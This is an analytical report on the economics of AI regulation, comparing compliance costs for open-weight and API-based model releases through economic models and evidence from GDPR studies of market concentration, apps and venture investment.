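Not all of that is due to openness. *Frontier AI Auditing* holds that finding the most harm a system could do requires testing a version without safeguards, even if the company never publishes the weights. When a company sells API access, a thief could still steal the weights, or a user could find a way around the filters. But the company can release Alder Max to a few customers, watch what they do with it and continue testing. With open weights, it has to finish all the tests it considers necessary before the upload, so more thorough testing delays the release as well as costing more money.

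After release, API access becomes the more expensive form because monitoring costs grow with use. The model also changes with each update or new filter. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends continuous automated monitoring of API behavior and certificates that lapse when the system changes materially. A published version of Alder Max stays the same, so updates do not make its test results obsolete, although a new technique for removing safeguards could.

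Open weights also move some of the testing costs to outsiders. Auditors of a closed model need secure environments that protect the company's secrets, and researchers pay for every request. Once the weights are public, anyone with suitable hardware can test them, though this may not be cheaper for the tester. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* cites a large 2022 comparison in which API fees ranged from $85 to $10,926 per model, while each open model took 540 to 4,200 hours of chip time. The developer saves money, but it learns the results after it can no longer withdraw the model.

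The form of release therefore has a clearer effect on when the company pays than on how much. A company that releases open weights pays most of the cost before release, while one that offers API access pays more of it year by year.

### The same bill for a small and a large laboratory

Suppose two laboratories must each spend €1 million on tests and documents for a new model. The small one trained its model with €50 million from investors, using just over 10^25 operations, and the large one spent €500 million on a bigger model. These figures are invented, except for the rough size of the €1 million bill.

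| | Small laboratory | Large laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Training cost | €50 million | €500 million |
| Annual revenue | €10 million | €10 billion |
| Bill as a share of training cost | 2% | 0.2% |
| Bill as a share of revenue | 10% | 0.01% |
| Share of revenue with €0.4 million for tests on altered weights | 14% | 0.014% |

The cost of evaluation and documentation is bearable for both laboratories compared with the cost of training. Investors who have put €50 million into a model can probably find another €1 million to release it. But the cost is a thousand times larger as a share of the small laboratory's revenue, which matters once investors expect the laboratory to cover its own expenses.

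*Why Compliance Costs of AI Commercialization May Be Holding Start-Ups Back*, an article in the student-run Kennedy School Review, simulates a rise in fixed compliance costs and draws on the experience of PerceptIn, a start-up that makes self-driving vehicles. When these costs rise by 200%, the operating margin of a hypothetical start-up falls from 13% to minus 7%, while a technology giant's margin barely changes. The result follows from the assumptions. A 200% rise adds twice the original cost, so a fall of 20 percentage points means that the start-up was already spending 10% of its revenue on fixed compliance costs, the same share as the small laboratory in the table. A firm that spends 0.01% would lose 0.02 percentage points.

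PerceptIn's own costs were higher still. For a pilot project in a European city, it budgeted $10,000 to deal with regulators and spent $200,000. But it needed permission in each place to put vehicles on public streets, whereas the developer of a language model can reuse most of its documents everywhere. So PerceptIn's experience is better evidence that small firms misjudge compliance costs than of how high those costs are for AI models.

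Small firms may also pay more for the same hour of work. Rinehart compares the $56.40 an hour that California's economists assumed for a risk assessment with the $148 that an outside cybersecurity consultant charges. A large company has such people on staff and can reuse the procedures it wrote for one model on the next.

Legal thresholds reduce the effect. EU law would not have required most of the testing if the small laboratory had stayed below 10^25 operations. Above that threshold, fixed costs favour large firms because they take up a smaller share of a large firm's budget. Whether this advantage reshapes the market depends on how large the costs remain.

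### Which tasks AI can make cheap

O'Keefe and Frazier, legal scholars who place themselves on opposite sides of the debate about regulating AI, expect compliance costs to fall because AI systems will be able to do many of the tasks cheaply and without supervision. These tasks include running tests, attacking a model to find its weaknesses, compiling transparency reports, watching for incidents, following changes in the law and corresponding with regulators. Some leading developers already use models to attack other models this way. If a small laboratory can buy the same work for a few thousand euros, it no longer needs a compliance department to compete with a large laboratory.

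O'Keefe and Frazier propose writing this into law through an "automatability trigger", a clause that delays a rule until software can do most of the work of complying with it. Their example is a hypothetical bill against exporting, without permission, the weights of models that make it much easier for an untrained person to engineer a pathogen. The bill would take effect only once every affected firm could buy an automated test for at most $10,000 per model, with error rates of no more than 1%. For the small laboratory above, $10,000 is about 0.1% of revenue. They acknowledge that a dangerous model may appear before the test is available.

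The total cost of evaluation may not fall as individual tasks get cheaper, because developers may have to do more of them. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the average price of running a well-known programming benchmark stayed roughly constant even as the price of using AI models fell, and for some models it rose to thousands of dollars. Some tests are also harder to shorten than others. According to *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck*, testers can cut simple question-and-answer benchmarks to a hundredth of their size and still rank models correctly, but they can cut tests of agents only to about a third, and they have no general method for shortening tests that involve training a model. Tests on altered weights involve training, so they may stay expensive for longer, although fine-tuning costs far less than training from scratch.

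Other parts of the burden do not depend on the price of labour. If a law requires human testers, a company has to hire them, and it needs guards and locks to protect a data centre. Software cannot shorten a waiting period either. O'Keefe and Frazier give the example of a rule that would forbid developers to distribute the weights of their most advanced models for six months, even if they finished every test in a day.

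Similarly, an AI system can write an incident report, but the company is still liable for the fine if the report is wrong or late. O'Keefe and Frazier suggest that courts could presume that a firm complied if it used an approved tool properly, unless someone shows otherwise. Without such a rule, automation makes the paperwork cheaper but doesn't reduce the legal risk. Software can also estimate how likely Alder Max is to help an attacker, but managers still have to decide whether that risk is acceptable, and they are accountable for the decision.

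Automation may reduce the burden of API access more than that of open weights, because screening requests and updating documents are repetitive computer work and make up much of an API's running cost. With open weights, more of the burden comes from waiting, legal risk and a decision that the company cannot reverse, and automation does little to help with these.

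## What do economic models predict about regulation and openness?

A developer's choice between selling API access and publishing the weights depends on a safety rule's relative burden, which is the rule's cost under open weights minus its cost under API access. An expensive rule can leave the choice unchanged if it costs about the same either way. Several economic models of how developers choose between openness and control help show how large the relative burden must be to change a decision.

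### Why only the difference counts

The basic argument, which rests on reasoning rather than data, is that a compliance cost that is equal under API access and open weights affects whether a company releases a model, but not which form it chooses. Suppose, with invented figures, that the model Alder is worth €6 million to its developer under API access and €4 million with open weights, which bring in consulting work and draw customers to the company's other products. A rule that costs €1 million under either form leaves €5 million and €3 million, so the company still chooses API access. If the rule costs €7 million, both forms would lose money, so the company would not release Alder.

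A cost that falls more heavily on one form pushes developers towards the other. If the rule costs €3 million under API access and nothing under open weights, API access is worth €3 million and open weights €4 million, so the company publishes. If the rule instead costs €0.4 million under open weights only, API access moves further ahead. As long as at least one form is profitable, the company publishes the weights when

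value of open weights − value of API access > relative burden.

For Alder, the left side is minus €2 million, so the company publishes its weights only if complying with the rule costs at least €2 million more under API access than under open weights.

According to *Chapter 3 Static Discrete Choice Models*, adding a constant to the value of every option leaves the probability of each choice unchanged. But a heavy compliance burden can stop a release even when it is the same for API access and open weights, because a developer can avoid the cost by shelving the model.

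A compliance burden that is heavier for one release option than the other changes the decisions only of developers that were close to indifferent between them. An extra €0.4 million for tests on altered weights would lead a company to choose API access if it valued open weights at €0.3 million more than an API, but not if it valued them at €3 million more.

Compliance costs that are equal for open weights and API access can also make the market more closed, even if no developer switches from one to the other. Open releases usually earn less, so more of them are barely worthwhile. Suppose a university group values publishing its model at €0.5 million and has no servers from which to sell access. If compliance costs €1 million either way, the group won't release its model, while Alder will still offer its API.

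### A developer and a specialist

In *Modeling the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (2025), presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, Qiu and colleagues model this kind of choice as a game, a mathematical description of who decides what, in which order and with what payoff. A "generalist" builds a general-purpose AI model, and a "specialist" adapts it to a particular field. In the running example, the generalist is Alder's developer, and the specialist could be a software firm that fine-tunes Alder for hospitals.

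The generalist chooses a level of openness, ω, between 0 and 1. At 0, it does not release the AI model. Just above 0, it sells access but keeps the model closed, and at 1, it publishes every component without restrictions on use. The regulator sets a threshold, θ, above which an AI model counts as open source. If the generalist stays below θ, it pays a regulatory cost, p.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example below |
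|---|---|---|
| α₀ | Performance of the AI model when the generalist finishes it | 1 |
| α₁ | Performance after the specialist has improved it | 1 |
| δ | Generalist's share of the revenue from closed use | 0.5 |
| ε | Reputation and other indirect gains from openness | 0.15 |
| c | Cost of running the AI model | 0.01 |
| θ | Openness required to avoid the regulatory cost | 0.2 |
| p | Regulatory cost of staying below the threshold | Varies |

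The game starts when the generalist has already built an AI model with performance α₀ and the regulator has announced its rule. The two firms then bargain over δ. Next, the generalist chooses how open to be, or withdraws. Finally, the specialist decides how much to improve the AI model, and the improved version earns revenue equal to α₁. The payoffs are:

Generalist: [εω + δ(1 − ω)]α₁ − α₀ω − cα₁(1 − ω) − p, where p applies only if ω < θ

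Specialist: [1 − δ(1 − ω)]α₁ − (α₁ − α₀)²/ω − cα₁ω

As openness (ω) rises, the generalist receives a smaller share of paid revenue but gains reputation. It spends more on documenting and releasing the AI model (α₀ω) and less on running it. The specialist keeps more of the revenue but takes on more of the running costs. The specialist's cost of improving the model is divided by ω, so improvement is prohibitively expensive when the model is nearly closed and becomes cheaper as it opens.

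The share δ is worth most to a company that has nothing else to sell. In the interview study *From OSS to Open Source AI* (2026), one participant thought start-ups that earn their money from API access were unlikely to publish their models, because "for small companies, the model itself is all they have". A large company can give a model away and earn money from its other services.

Qiu and colleagues solve the game backwards. They first find the specialist's best improvement at each level of openness, which gives α₁ = α₀ + ω[1 − δ(1 − ω) − cω]/2, and then find the best openness for a generalist that foresees this response. Without regulation, generalists with strong models tend to keep them closed, because these models earn plenty without a specialist's help. Generalists with weaker models often open them partly, because a specialist's improvements add proportionally more.

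Real releases show a similar pattern. In the data that Qiu and colleagues collected, closed models were several months ahead of open ones, and Google released weaker open models alongside its strongest closed ones. But this only shows that the game is consistent with what developers did, because worries about misuse could also lead a company to keep its strongest model closed.

### When a penalty makes opening pay

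A closed generalist that wants to avoid p compares staying closed with opening exactly as far as the threshold. Setting the two payoffs equal gives the indifference condition:

p = θ(δ + α₀/α₁ − ε − c)α₁

If p is smaller than this, the generalist stays closed and pays. If p is larger, it opens, provided opening is still profitable. The sum in brackets is the net cost of openness. The generalist loses its share of revenue and pays for documentation, but gains reputation and saves on running costs.

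With the values in the table, the sum is 0.5 + 1 − 0.15 − 0.01 = 1.34. The generalist earns 0.49 − p from a closed AI model and 0.49 − 1.34θ from one opened to the threshold θ. At a threshold of 0.2, these are equal when p = 0.2 × 1.34 = 0.268, so the generalist earns more by opening the model when the penalty p exceeds about 0.27.

| Threshold θ | Payoff from opening to the threshold | Penalty above which opening beats staying closed |
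|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.356 | 0.134 |
| 0.2 | 0.222 | 0.268 |
| 0.3 | 0.088 | 0.402 |
| 0.4 | −0.046 | None, because opening loses money |

The developer's payoff from opening the model falls to zero when the penalty θ reaches 0.49/1.34, or about 0.37. Above that level, the developer would rather withdraw than open the model, but it will still sell access to a closed model if the penalty is below 0.49. If the penalty is higher than 0.49, it leaves the market.

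This example holds δ and α₁ fixed, but both can vary in the game. If the specialist responds to openness of 0.2 as the formula for α₁ predicts, it raises performance to 1.06. The generalist shares in the extra revenue, so a penalty of about 0.24 is enough to make it open, and it can accept thresholds up to about 0.40. The revenue split can also change because the firms bargain after learning the rule.

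### Who gains and who loses

In some cases the rule helps both firms. Qiu and colleagues give an example with a weak AI model, where α₀ = 0.1, ε = 0.1 and c = 0.05. Without regulation, the generalist keeps the model almost fully closed, the specialist barely improves it, and each firm earns about 0.048. With an openness threshold of 0.6 and a penalty of 0.05, the generalist opens the model to the threshold and the specialist raises its performance to 0.275. The generalist's earnings rise to 0.058 and the specialist's to 0.109.

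The firms could not reach this result alone because the generalist could not credibly promise to open its model. In the new bargain, the generalist receives 97% of revenue from closed use. Without a penalty, it could agree to that share, stay closed and earn 0.092. The penalty reduces that payoff to 0.042, so the generalist does better by opening its model, and the specialist can safely accept the bargain.

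The indifference condition overestimates the penalty needed in this case. With δ = 0.97 and α₁ = 0.275, it gives about 0.20, four times the penalty that was enough. The formula uses the same final performance for open and closed release, but here opening almost triples performance. It is more accurate for strong AI models, which a specialist can improve only slightly.

With a strong AI model, openness mostly transfers money from the generalist to the specialist. In the example with θ = 0.2 and a fixed split, the specialist gains about 0.10 and the generalist loses 0.27. Qiu and colleagues point to Meta, which gave up licensing revenue when it released the weights of its Llama models. Other developers used those weights to build Vicuna and Alpaca, which outperformed the original.

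A penalty that is too low for its threshold costs the generalist money without making the AI model any more open. With θ = 0.2 and p = 0.1, the generalist in the example stays closed and its payoff falls from 0.49 to 0.39. Qiu and colleagues count this as a deadweight loss, meaning that the firms lose and nobody benefits. That is right only if the payment achieves nothing else. Under the AI Act, a closed developer's compliance costs pay for a technical file that the AI Office can request, and the game's payoffs don't include any value from that file.

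If both the threshold and the penalty are too high, the generalist withdraws. In the example, this happens at θ = 0.5 and p = 0.6, where every form of release would lose money. The specialist then earns nothing either. Qiu and colleagues therefore advise regulators to set thresholds developers can reach and to scale penalties with performance, since developers of strong AI models may treat a flat penalty as a business expense.

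### Does the game match the AI Act?

The game fits the open-source exemption for models below 10^25 operations. If Alder's developer published under a free licence, it would avoid paperwork that costs p, so the relative burden of open weights is −p.

However, the exemption probably saves a developer only tens of thousands of euros. Revenue in the example is 1, so a penalty of 0.27 is 27% of the revenue Alder earns for the two firms. If that revenue were €10 million, the penalty would have to be €2.7 million, whereas even a €50,000 saving would be only 0.5% of revenue.

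The EU's threshold is also higher than 0.2, because a developer has to publish the weights to qualify. Solaiman's scale of release has six levels, and downloadable models are at the fifth. If the levels are evenly spaced between 0 and 1, the threshold is about 0.8, well above the point at which the developer in the example would rather withdraw than open its model.

Some of this result comes from assumptions that make openness look too expensive. In the example, documenting and releasing a fully open model costs as much as all the revenue it earns, which is implausible for a company that has already trained it. The game also assumes that a developer gives up paid revenue in proportion to openness, while the Commission lets a developer sell API access alongside a free download. Relaxing these assumptions changes the penalty a great deal:

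| Opening Alder to θ = 0.8 | Sum in brackets | Penalty needed | With revenue of €10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values from the example | 1.34 | None works | None works |
| Documentation and release cost a tenth as much | 0.44 | 0.35 | €3.5 million |
| The company also keeps four fifths of its paid revenue | 0.04 | 0.03 | €0.3 million |

Even in the last row, the exemption saves too little to make the company open Alder. But if the gain in reputation were slightly larger, the sum would be negative and the company would publish without any penalty. The exemption can therefore change the decision only for the few developers that are already close to publishing. The rest would either publish anyway and receive a small reward, or stay closed and bear a small cost.

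The game has the wrong structure for systemic-risk models. Qiu and colleagues describe the Act as exempting open-source models from disclosure and documentation duties, and do not discuss the limit at 10^25 operations, above which the duties apply to both forms of release. If Alder Max's developer pays p whichever way it releases the model, p does not affect the choice between them, and raising it can only make the company withdraw. If open weights also require €0.4 million of tests on altered copies, the relative burden is positive and favours API access. A tougher regime then makes open release less likely, the reverse of what the game predicts.

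The game also treats the regulatory cost as certain. In practice, a developer can break a rule and hope nobody notices. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) models that decision with figures based on Indian data-protection law. Compliance costs 100 million rupees a year, while a breach that the authority punishes costs 3.5 billion in fines and lost reputation. If the chance of this is 15%, the expected loss is 525 million rupees and the firm complies, but it stops complying if the chance falls below about 3%.

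The effective burden on Alder's developer is therefore the cost of complying or the expected cost of being caught, whichever is lower. Weak enforcement reduces any push towards either form of release. The reduction could be uneven, because outsiders can easily inspect published weights, while an authority may need a company's cooperation to examine a closed model.

According to *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), the EU's product liability directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, but applies in full when a company distributes open weights as part of a commercial offering. A volunteer group benefits from this exemption, but a company that publishes Alder to sell consulting may not. Under this directive, the relative burden depends more on how the developer earns its money than on whether it publishes the weights.

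### Future gains and possible harms

Qiu and colleagues represent all the indirect benefits of openness with a single number, ε, which the generalist receives at once. *Competing for the Future of AI* (Jamison and Yu, 2026) suggests that this misses the main reason for publishing. The paper combines data from Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, with the models' documentation to estimate how developers weigh the costs and benefits of openness. The estimated short-term benefits covered less than half of the immediate costs.

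In some economic models, a developer that publishes its weights learns from how other firms adapt them and builds a better successor, which attracts more users. A developer that expects these gains will accept a larger relative compliance burden before it stops publishing weights. A rule that discourages outsiders from adapting a model could deter publication more than its direct cost suggests, because the developer would expect to learn less.

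Jamison and Yu inferred these future gains rather than observing them directly. They assumed that developers choose openness to maximise their long-term profit, and calculated how large the future gains must be to justify the choices they saw. If Alder's developer published the weights out of idealism, or to undercut a rival, their method would count that motive as an expected gain. The estimate therefore gives more support to the claim that immediate revenue does not explain open releases than to the claim that learning from users does.

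The game also leaves out possible harm to the public. More openness and higher performance are always good in it, although Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that a regulator has to consider safety. *Staged Access and Liability for Dual-Use Artificial Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) models AI that is useful for both protection and attack. Some users can get access while an attacker is still excluded, and policy sets the length of this period and the developer's liability for harm. Depending on the model's parameter values, the result is to withhold the AI, release it in stages or release it at once.

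A longer period of restricted access calls for liability at least as high as for a shorter one, because the incentive can take effect before the attacker gets access. But delay also deprives everyone else of a useful tool, which can justify a shorter period and only partial liability. A developer can restrict access only while it controls the weights. Once harm is counted, it may therefore make more sense to compare publishing now with publishing later, an option that Qiu and colleagues leave out.

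### How weak rules for downstream firms can reduce safety

Where a rule falls in the supply chain can matter as much as its cost. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, study a game with the same two firms, but here they invest in safety. The generalist brings the technology to a safety level β₀, the specialist raises it to β₁, and they share revenue that grows with β₁. The regulator can set a minimum level for either firm or both. In the simplest version, the payoffs are:

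Generalist: δβ₁ − β₀²

Specialist: (1 − δ)β₁ − (β₁ − β₀)²

Suppose the firms split revenue equally. Without regulation, the generalist invests in safety up to a level of 0.25 and the specialist adds another 0.25, so final safety is 0.50 and each firm earns 0.1875. Suppose a regulator then requires the specialist to reach at least 0.49. The rule appears to require no change, because the product already reaches 0.50 without it.

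But the generalist can now stop investing in safety. The specialist then has to do all the safety work, which costs 0.240 of its 0.245 revenue, and it complies because a small profit is better than none. The generalist's payoff rises to 0.245, and final safety falls from 0.50 to 0.49. When Laufer and colleagues let the firms renegotiate their shares, the generalist gets 88% of the revenue, and safety again falls to 0.49.

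With the equal split held fixed, a minimum of 0.38 causes a larger drop, reducing final safety to 0.38, almost a quarter below the unregulated level. A minimum of 0.30 has no effect, because the generalist would earn less by relying on it than by investing as before. A minimum above 0.50 cannot lower safety, because it requires more than the firms were already doing.

Minimum safety levels for both firms work better. If the generalist must reach 0.5 and the specialist 1.0, safety doubles and each firm earns 0.25 instead of 0.1875. Even without the rule, both firms would have gained if both had invested more in safety, but neither could trust the other to do it. The specialist moves last and would save money by doing less than it had promised. Regulation makes the promises binding, which may help explain why some companies ask for it.

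Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak requirement on the specialist backfires whenever the two firms share revenue and the cost of safety rises with the square of the investment. They find the same effect in simulations where the firms also invest in performance. The result depends on customers paying for safety, because otherwise the generalist would have no safety investment to cut. Laufer and colleagues also treat safety as a single quantity that either firm can supply. A firm that builds hospital software can add privacy controls to the generalist's model, but it may be unable to remove a dangerous ability that the original training created.

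The AI Act regulates both model developers and the specialists that adapt their models, so it does not match the case in which only specialists face a rule. The open-source exemption comes closer, because it relieves the model's developer of paperwork while a company that builds the model into a medical device may still face the rules for high-risk systems. But a developer that gives its weights away receives little of the device's revenue, so it would have little commercial reason to invest in the device's safety even without the exemption.

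If the generalist receives only a tenth of the revenue, requirements between 0.475 and 0.50 backfire. Under an equal split, that range widens to between 0.375 and 0.50. Weak downstream rules are therefore a greater concern for models sold through an API, because their developers share in their customers' revenue and can save more by leaving safety to those customers.

### Competition and openness mandates

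A rule that forces developers to be open can change what they charge. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an established developer, a later rival, and a firm that adapts either developer's AI model for its users. In the first period, the established developer chooses a fee and a level of openness. In the second, the firm stays or switches to the rival.

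Openness makes the established developer's AI model cheaper to adapt, so the firm uses it more. But published tools and technical details also make it easier to adapt the rival's. The firm's experience works in the opposite direction, because what it has learned about one AI model makes that one cheaper to keep using. If both developers charge the same low fee in the second period, the firm stays when

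kQ₁ ≥ η₁,

where η₁ is the established developer's openness in the first period, Q₁ is how much the firm used its AI model, and k is the strength of learning from experience.

The established developer has three strategies. It can "harvest", with full openness and a high fee, and accept that the firm will leave. It can "defend" its position by keeping the high fee but restricting openness. Or it can "dominate" by charging a low fee, which encourages enough use that the firm will stay even though the AI model is fairly open. With the values that Xu and colleagues use for one of their illustrations, their formulas give:

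| Strength of learning, k | Best strategy | First-period fee | Openness (maximum 1.5) | Use in the first period | Supplier in the second period |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Harvest | 2.5 | 1.50 | 3.13 | Rival |
| 0.20 | Defend | 2.5 | 0.33 | 1.67 | Established developer |
| 0.26 | Dominate | 0.5 | 1.41 | 5.42 | Established developer |

If a law requires full openness, nothing changes under "harvest". Under "defend", the law raises openness and welfare, defined here as the profits of all the firms plus the benefit to users. Under "dominate", full openness would help the rival so much that the firm would leave no matter what the developer charged. The developer then no longer has a reason to keep its fee low, so it switches to "harvest".

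At k = 0.26, the mandate raises openness only from 1.41 to 1.50, but the fee rises from 0.5 to 2.5. Use falls by 42% in the first period and rises by 4% in the second, when the firm benefits from the rival's cheaper adaptation. Total welfare falls by about 3%. Xu and colleagues call this an "openness trap".

In this illustration, the trap occurs only in a narrow part of the range analyzed, which runs from k = 0 to k = 0.267. Below about 0.19, the same mandate changes nothing because the developer already chooses full openness. Between about 0.19 and 0.257 it raises welfare, and above that it lowers welfare. At k = 0.25, for example, welfare rises by about 6% because the second-period gain outweighs the first-period loss. Other parameters would give different ranges, so these results do not show how common the trap would be in practice.

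The result also depends on experience with one model being hard to transfer to another. If a hospital-software firm can reuse most of what it learned from Alder with another model, the developer finds it harder to keep the firm by charging a low fee, and the trap can disappear. A mandate's effect also changes when rivals can choose whether to enter the market. In one of the paper's extensions, a mandate raises welfare when it lets in a rival that the established developer would otherwise have kept out.

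The game also has implications for closed products. Xu and colleagues consider a merger between the established developer and the firm that adapts its AI model, after which the merged company uses only its own model. The merger removes the fee between the two firms, so first-period use rises to 6.25 in the illustration. When learning is weak, however, users lose more from being cut off from the rival's model. At k = 0.10, the merger lowers second-period use from 14.1 to about 10.2. When learning is stronger, at k = 0.26, the merger raises it from 13.6 to 16.4. If compliance burdens encourage developers to build their own applications, the effect on users will depend partly on how much those applications gain from experience with a single model.

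Xu and colleagues leave out compliance costs and the benefits of safety, so their game cannot show whether an openness mandate is worthwhile overall. The AI Act contains no such mandate. A technical file sent to the AI Office helps a rival adapt its own AI model only if someone leaks it, and a public summary of training data helps much less than published weights and tools would. A regulator that needs information to check a model's safety can ask for it confidentially, without giving the developer the same reason to raise its fee.

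## What did the GDPR do to market concentration, and does the lesson carry over?

Economic models can show which way a rule pushes developers, but their estimates of how strongly it does so depend on the numbers put into them. For the GDPR, the EU's privacy law, economists have measured what happened to websites, apps, start-ups and the customers of cloud companies after it took effect on 25 May 2018.

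### Which suppliers websites kept

A website usually relies on outside companies (web technology vendors) to sell its advertising space, count its visitors, host its videos and connect it to social media. When someone opens a page, the browser contacts the vendors' servers and often sends them an identifier from a cookie, a small file that lets a vendor recognise the same browser later. The GDPR counts such identifiers as personal data, so every vendor on a page could cause legal trouble.

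Researchers can observe these contacts by loading a page and recording which servers the browser reaches. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg did this in *Privacy & market concentration* (2020) for more than 27,000 websites, taken from the 2,000 most popular in each EU country, the United States, Canada and the world. They scanned the sites through a connection that made them appear to be in France, just before the deadline and 13 more times by early December 2018. The average site used 14.5 vendors before the deadline and 12.4 a week after it, a fall of 15%. Advertising vendors lost the most, about 24% of their links to websites, and only vendors of privacy-compliance tools gained.

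To measure concentration, Johnson and colleagues used the Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI), which competition authorities use when they review mergers. They defined a vendor's market share, s, as its percentage of all links between websites and vendors, and added up the squares:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index is the sum of the squares of vendors' percentage market shares. It is close to 0 when many vendors have tiny shares and reaches 10,000 when one vendor has the whole market. Suppose websites have 100 links to vendors, with 60 to vendor A, 30 to B and 10 to C. The index is 3,600 + 900 + 100 = 4,600. If websites then cut three links to A, six to B and six to C, the vendors' shares of the remaining 85 links are about 67%, 28% and 5%, and the index rises to about 5,300. The market is more concentrated, even though every vendor lost links, because A lost the smallest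 percentage of its links.

Something similar happened after the GDPR deadline:

| Vendors | HHI before | HHI one week after | Change after one week | Change after 27 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 146 | 171 | +17.3% | +0.6% |
| Advertising | 348 | 436 | +25.3% | +6.3% |
| Hosting | 1,892 | 1,936 | +2.3% | −1.5% |
| Audience measurement | 4,116 | 4,355 | +5.8% | −0.2% |
| Social media | 4,251 | 4,412 | +3.8% | −3.6% |

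The 17% rise in the first row left the index at only 171, far below the 2,500 points above which American competition authorities then called a market highly concentrated. But that row treats advertising exchanges and video hosts as competitors in a single market, which they are not. Audience measurement and social media were already far above 2,500, and each gained more than 100 points, enough to have drawn the authorities' attention if a merger had caused the rise.

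Google and Facebook account for the overall rise in concentration. Sites that had used both Google's advertising platform and a competitor's, then dropped one, kept Google's 98.9% of the time. Google's combined share of all links grew from 28.8% to 31.9%, and Facebook's from 3.4% to 3.6%. Without the two companies, the concentration index would have fallen by 6%. Both companies still lost customers. The share of sites using Google Analytics, for instance, fell from 78% to 72%.

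The index rose by 19% among vendors that probably handled personal data and by 6% among the rest, as one would expect if a privacy law caused the rise. This pattern matters because the study has no control group. Sites outside the EU could not serve as one because they must also obey the GDPR if they target Europeans. The main evidence for causation is timing, since three quarters of the fall in vendor use came within days of the deadline. The evidence is weaker for later months, when industry growth could have hidden a lasting effect.

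By the end of 2018, the average number of vendors and the overall index had returned to their starting levels. The final version of the study, *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), reports that the effect lasted in advertising, the category that regulators scrutinised most.

### A larger sample and a smaller rise

The other main study of web vendors found a much smaller increase in concentration. Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues (2022), in *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance*, followed 110,706 websites from May 2017 to November 2018, using a public archive that loads each site about twice a month. With a year of data from before the deadline, they could estimate how far vendor use jumped away from its earlier trend. They also sorted sites by the location of the owner and the audience:

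| Owner | Audience | Change in outside domains contacted | Change in outside domains that set cookies |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the EU | In the EU | −7.6% | −10.4% |
| In the EU | Elsewhere | −4.9% | −6.5% |
| Elsewhere | In the EU | −4.5% | −7.0% |
| Elsewhere | Elsewhere | −2.2% | −3.1% |

The GDPR does not apply to sites with no European owner or audience, which made up 62% of the sample, yet these sites also cut their contacts with vendors. An earlier version of the paper, by Batikas, Bechtold and colleagues, also reported cuts on sites with audiences outside the EU. Legal scholars use the term "Brussels effect" for cases where firms follow EU rules even where EU law does not bind them. The effect here was small and brief. By November 2018, sites with no European owner or audience contacted more outside domains than before the deadline.

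Peukert and colleagues found that the HHI rose by 1.7% (16 points from a base of 951), a tenth of the percentage rise that Johnson and colleagues reported. The HHI levels in the two studies differ because Johnson and colleagues counted Google Analytics, Google's advertising platform and its other services as separate vendors, while Peukert and colleagues treated Google as one firm. A single firm with a 29.7% share adds 881 points to the index.

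Google's combined share grew by 3.1 percentage points in one study and by about 0.3 in the other, a gap that the different counting does not explain. A likelier reason is that the archive visits websites from the United States, as Johnson and colleagues point out, so it records how sites treated American visitors. The larger sample also includes many less popular sites, and the estimate allows for existing trends. The 17% figure therefore describes what French visitors would have encountered in the week when fear of the new law was greatest, and is a poor estimate of the GDPR's effect on the worldwide market.

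### Apps, investment and the cost of data

The largest estimated effect is in mobile apps. Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared when the GDPR took effect, and launches of new apps fell by 47%.

The apps that left mostly had few users, so their loss may have mattered little. The apps that were never launched are a greater concern. Nobody can tell in advance which apps will succeed, so higher costs also discourage some that would have become popular. NBER's *Impacts of the European Union's Data Protection Regulations*, a summary from the American research institute that issued the paper, reports that the number of new apps that became successful fell by more than 40%. Using a model of demand and entry, Janßen and colleagues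 estimated that, in the long run, consumers would lose about a third of the benefit they get from apps.

This study also lacks an untreated group, since almost any app might have European users. Entry had already begun to fall in 2017. That is consistent with developers cutting investment because they expected higher costs, but it also makes other causes harder to rule out. New apps fell similarly in Apple's store, which suggests that the drop was not caused by a policy change at Google. But the Apple data do not cover exits, so it remains possible that Google removed some of the vanished apps for its own reasons. In a survey of 650 German developers who were still in business, one in seven said they had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch one.

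Venture investment offers a better comparison, because researchers can set European start-ups against American ones. *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation*, a 2021 study by Jia, Jin and Wagman, did this using deals from Crunchbase and VentureXpert (INFORMS, *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds*). *Economic research on privacy regulation*, a review by Johnson (2023), reports that the number of deals in the EU fell by 26% relative to the United States. New firms, firms that relied on data and firms that sold to consumers lost the most. The comparison's main weakness is that money moves freely across the Atlantic. If the GDPR led an investor to back a company in Boston instead of one in Berlin, that deal counts twice in the comparison, as a European loss and an American gain.

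Later work gives firmer evidence for a narrower claim, that foreign investors in particular held back. *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (Jin, Leccese and colleagues, 2025) compared data-dependent industries with other industries, in both Europe and the United States, before and after the GDPR. This removes the effect of any shock that hit all European start-ups, or data companies everywhere. Funding rounds with American investors and no European ones fell by 19% in data-dependent European industries, relative to the rest. The figure covers only part of the venture market, and it would overstate the loss if the same investors moved their money into less data-dependent European industries. It does not contradict the earlier 26%, which covers a broader set of deals.

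Evidence on costs comes from a large cloud company's records. *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024, revised February 2026) compares European firms with similar American ones from 2015 to 2021. Two years after the GDPR took effect, the European firms stored 26% less data and used 15% less computing power than the American firms.

To express this as a cost, Demirer and colleagues estimated how firms combine storage and computing, then calculated how large a hidden rise in the price of data would explain the cuts. They found that firms cannot easily replace one with the other, since they reduce the ratio of data to computing by only 3% to 4% when data becomes 10% more expensive relative to computing. The changes after 2018 were equivalent to a 22% rise in the cost of data. But data is a small part of what firms spend, so total production costs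 rose by only 0.6% in software, 0.2% in services and 0.1% in manufacturing. The increases were smaller for larger firms.

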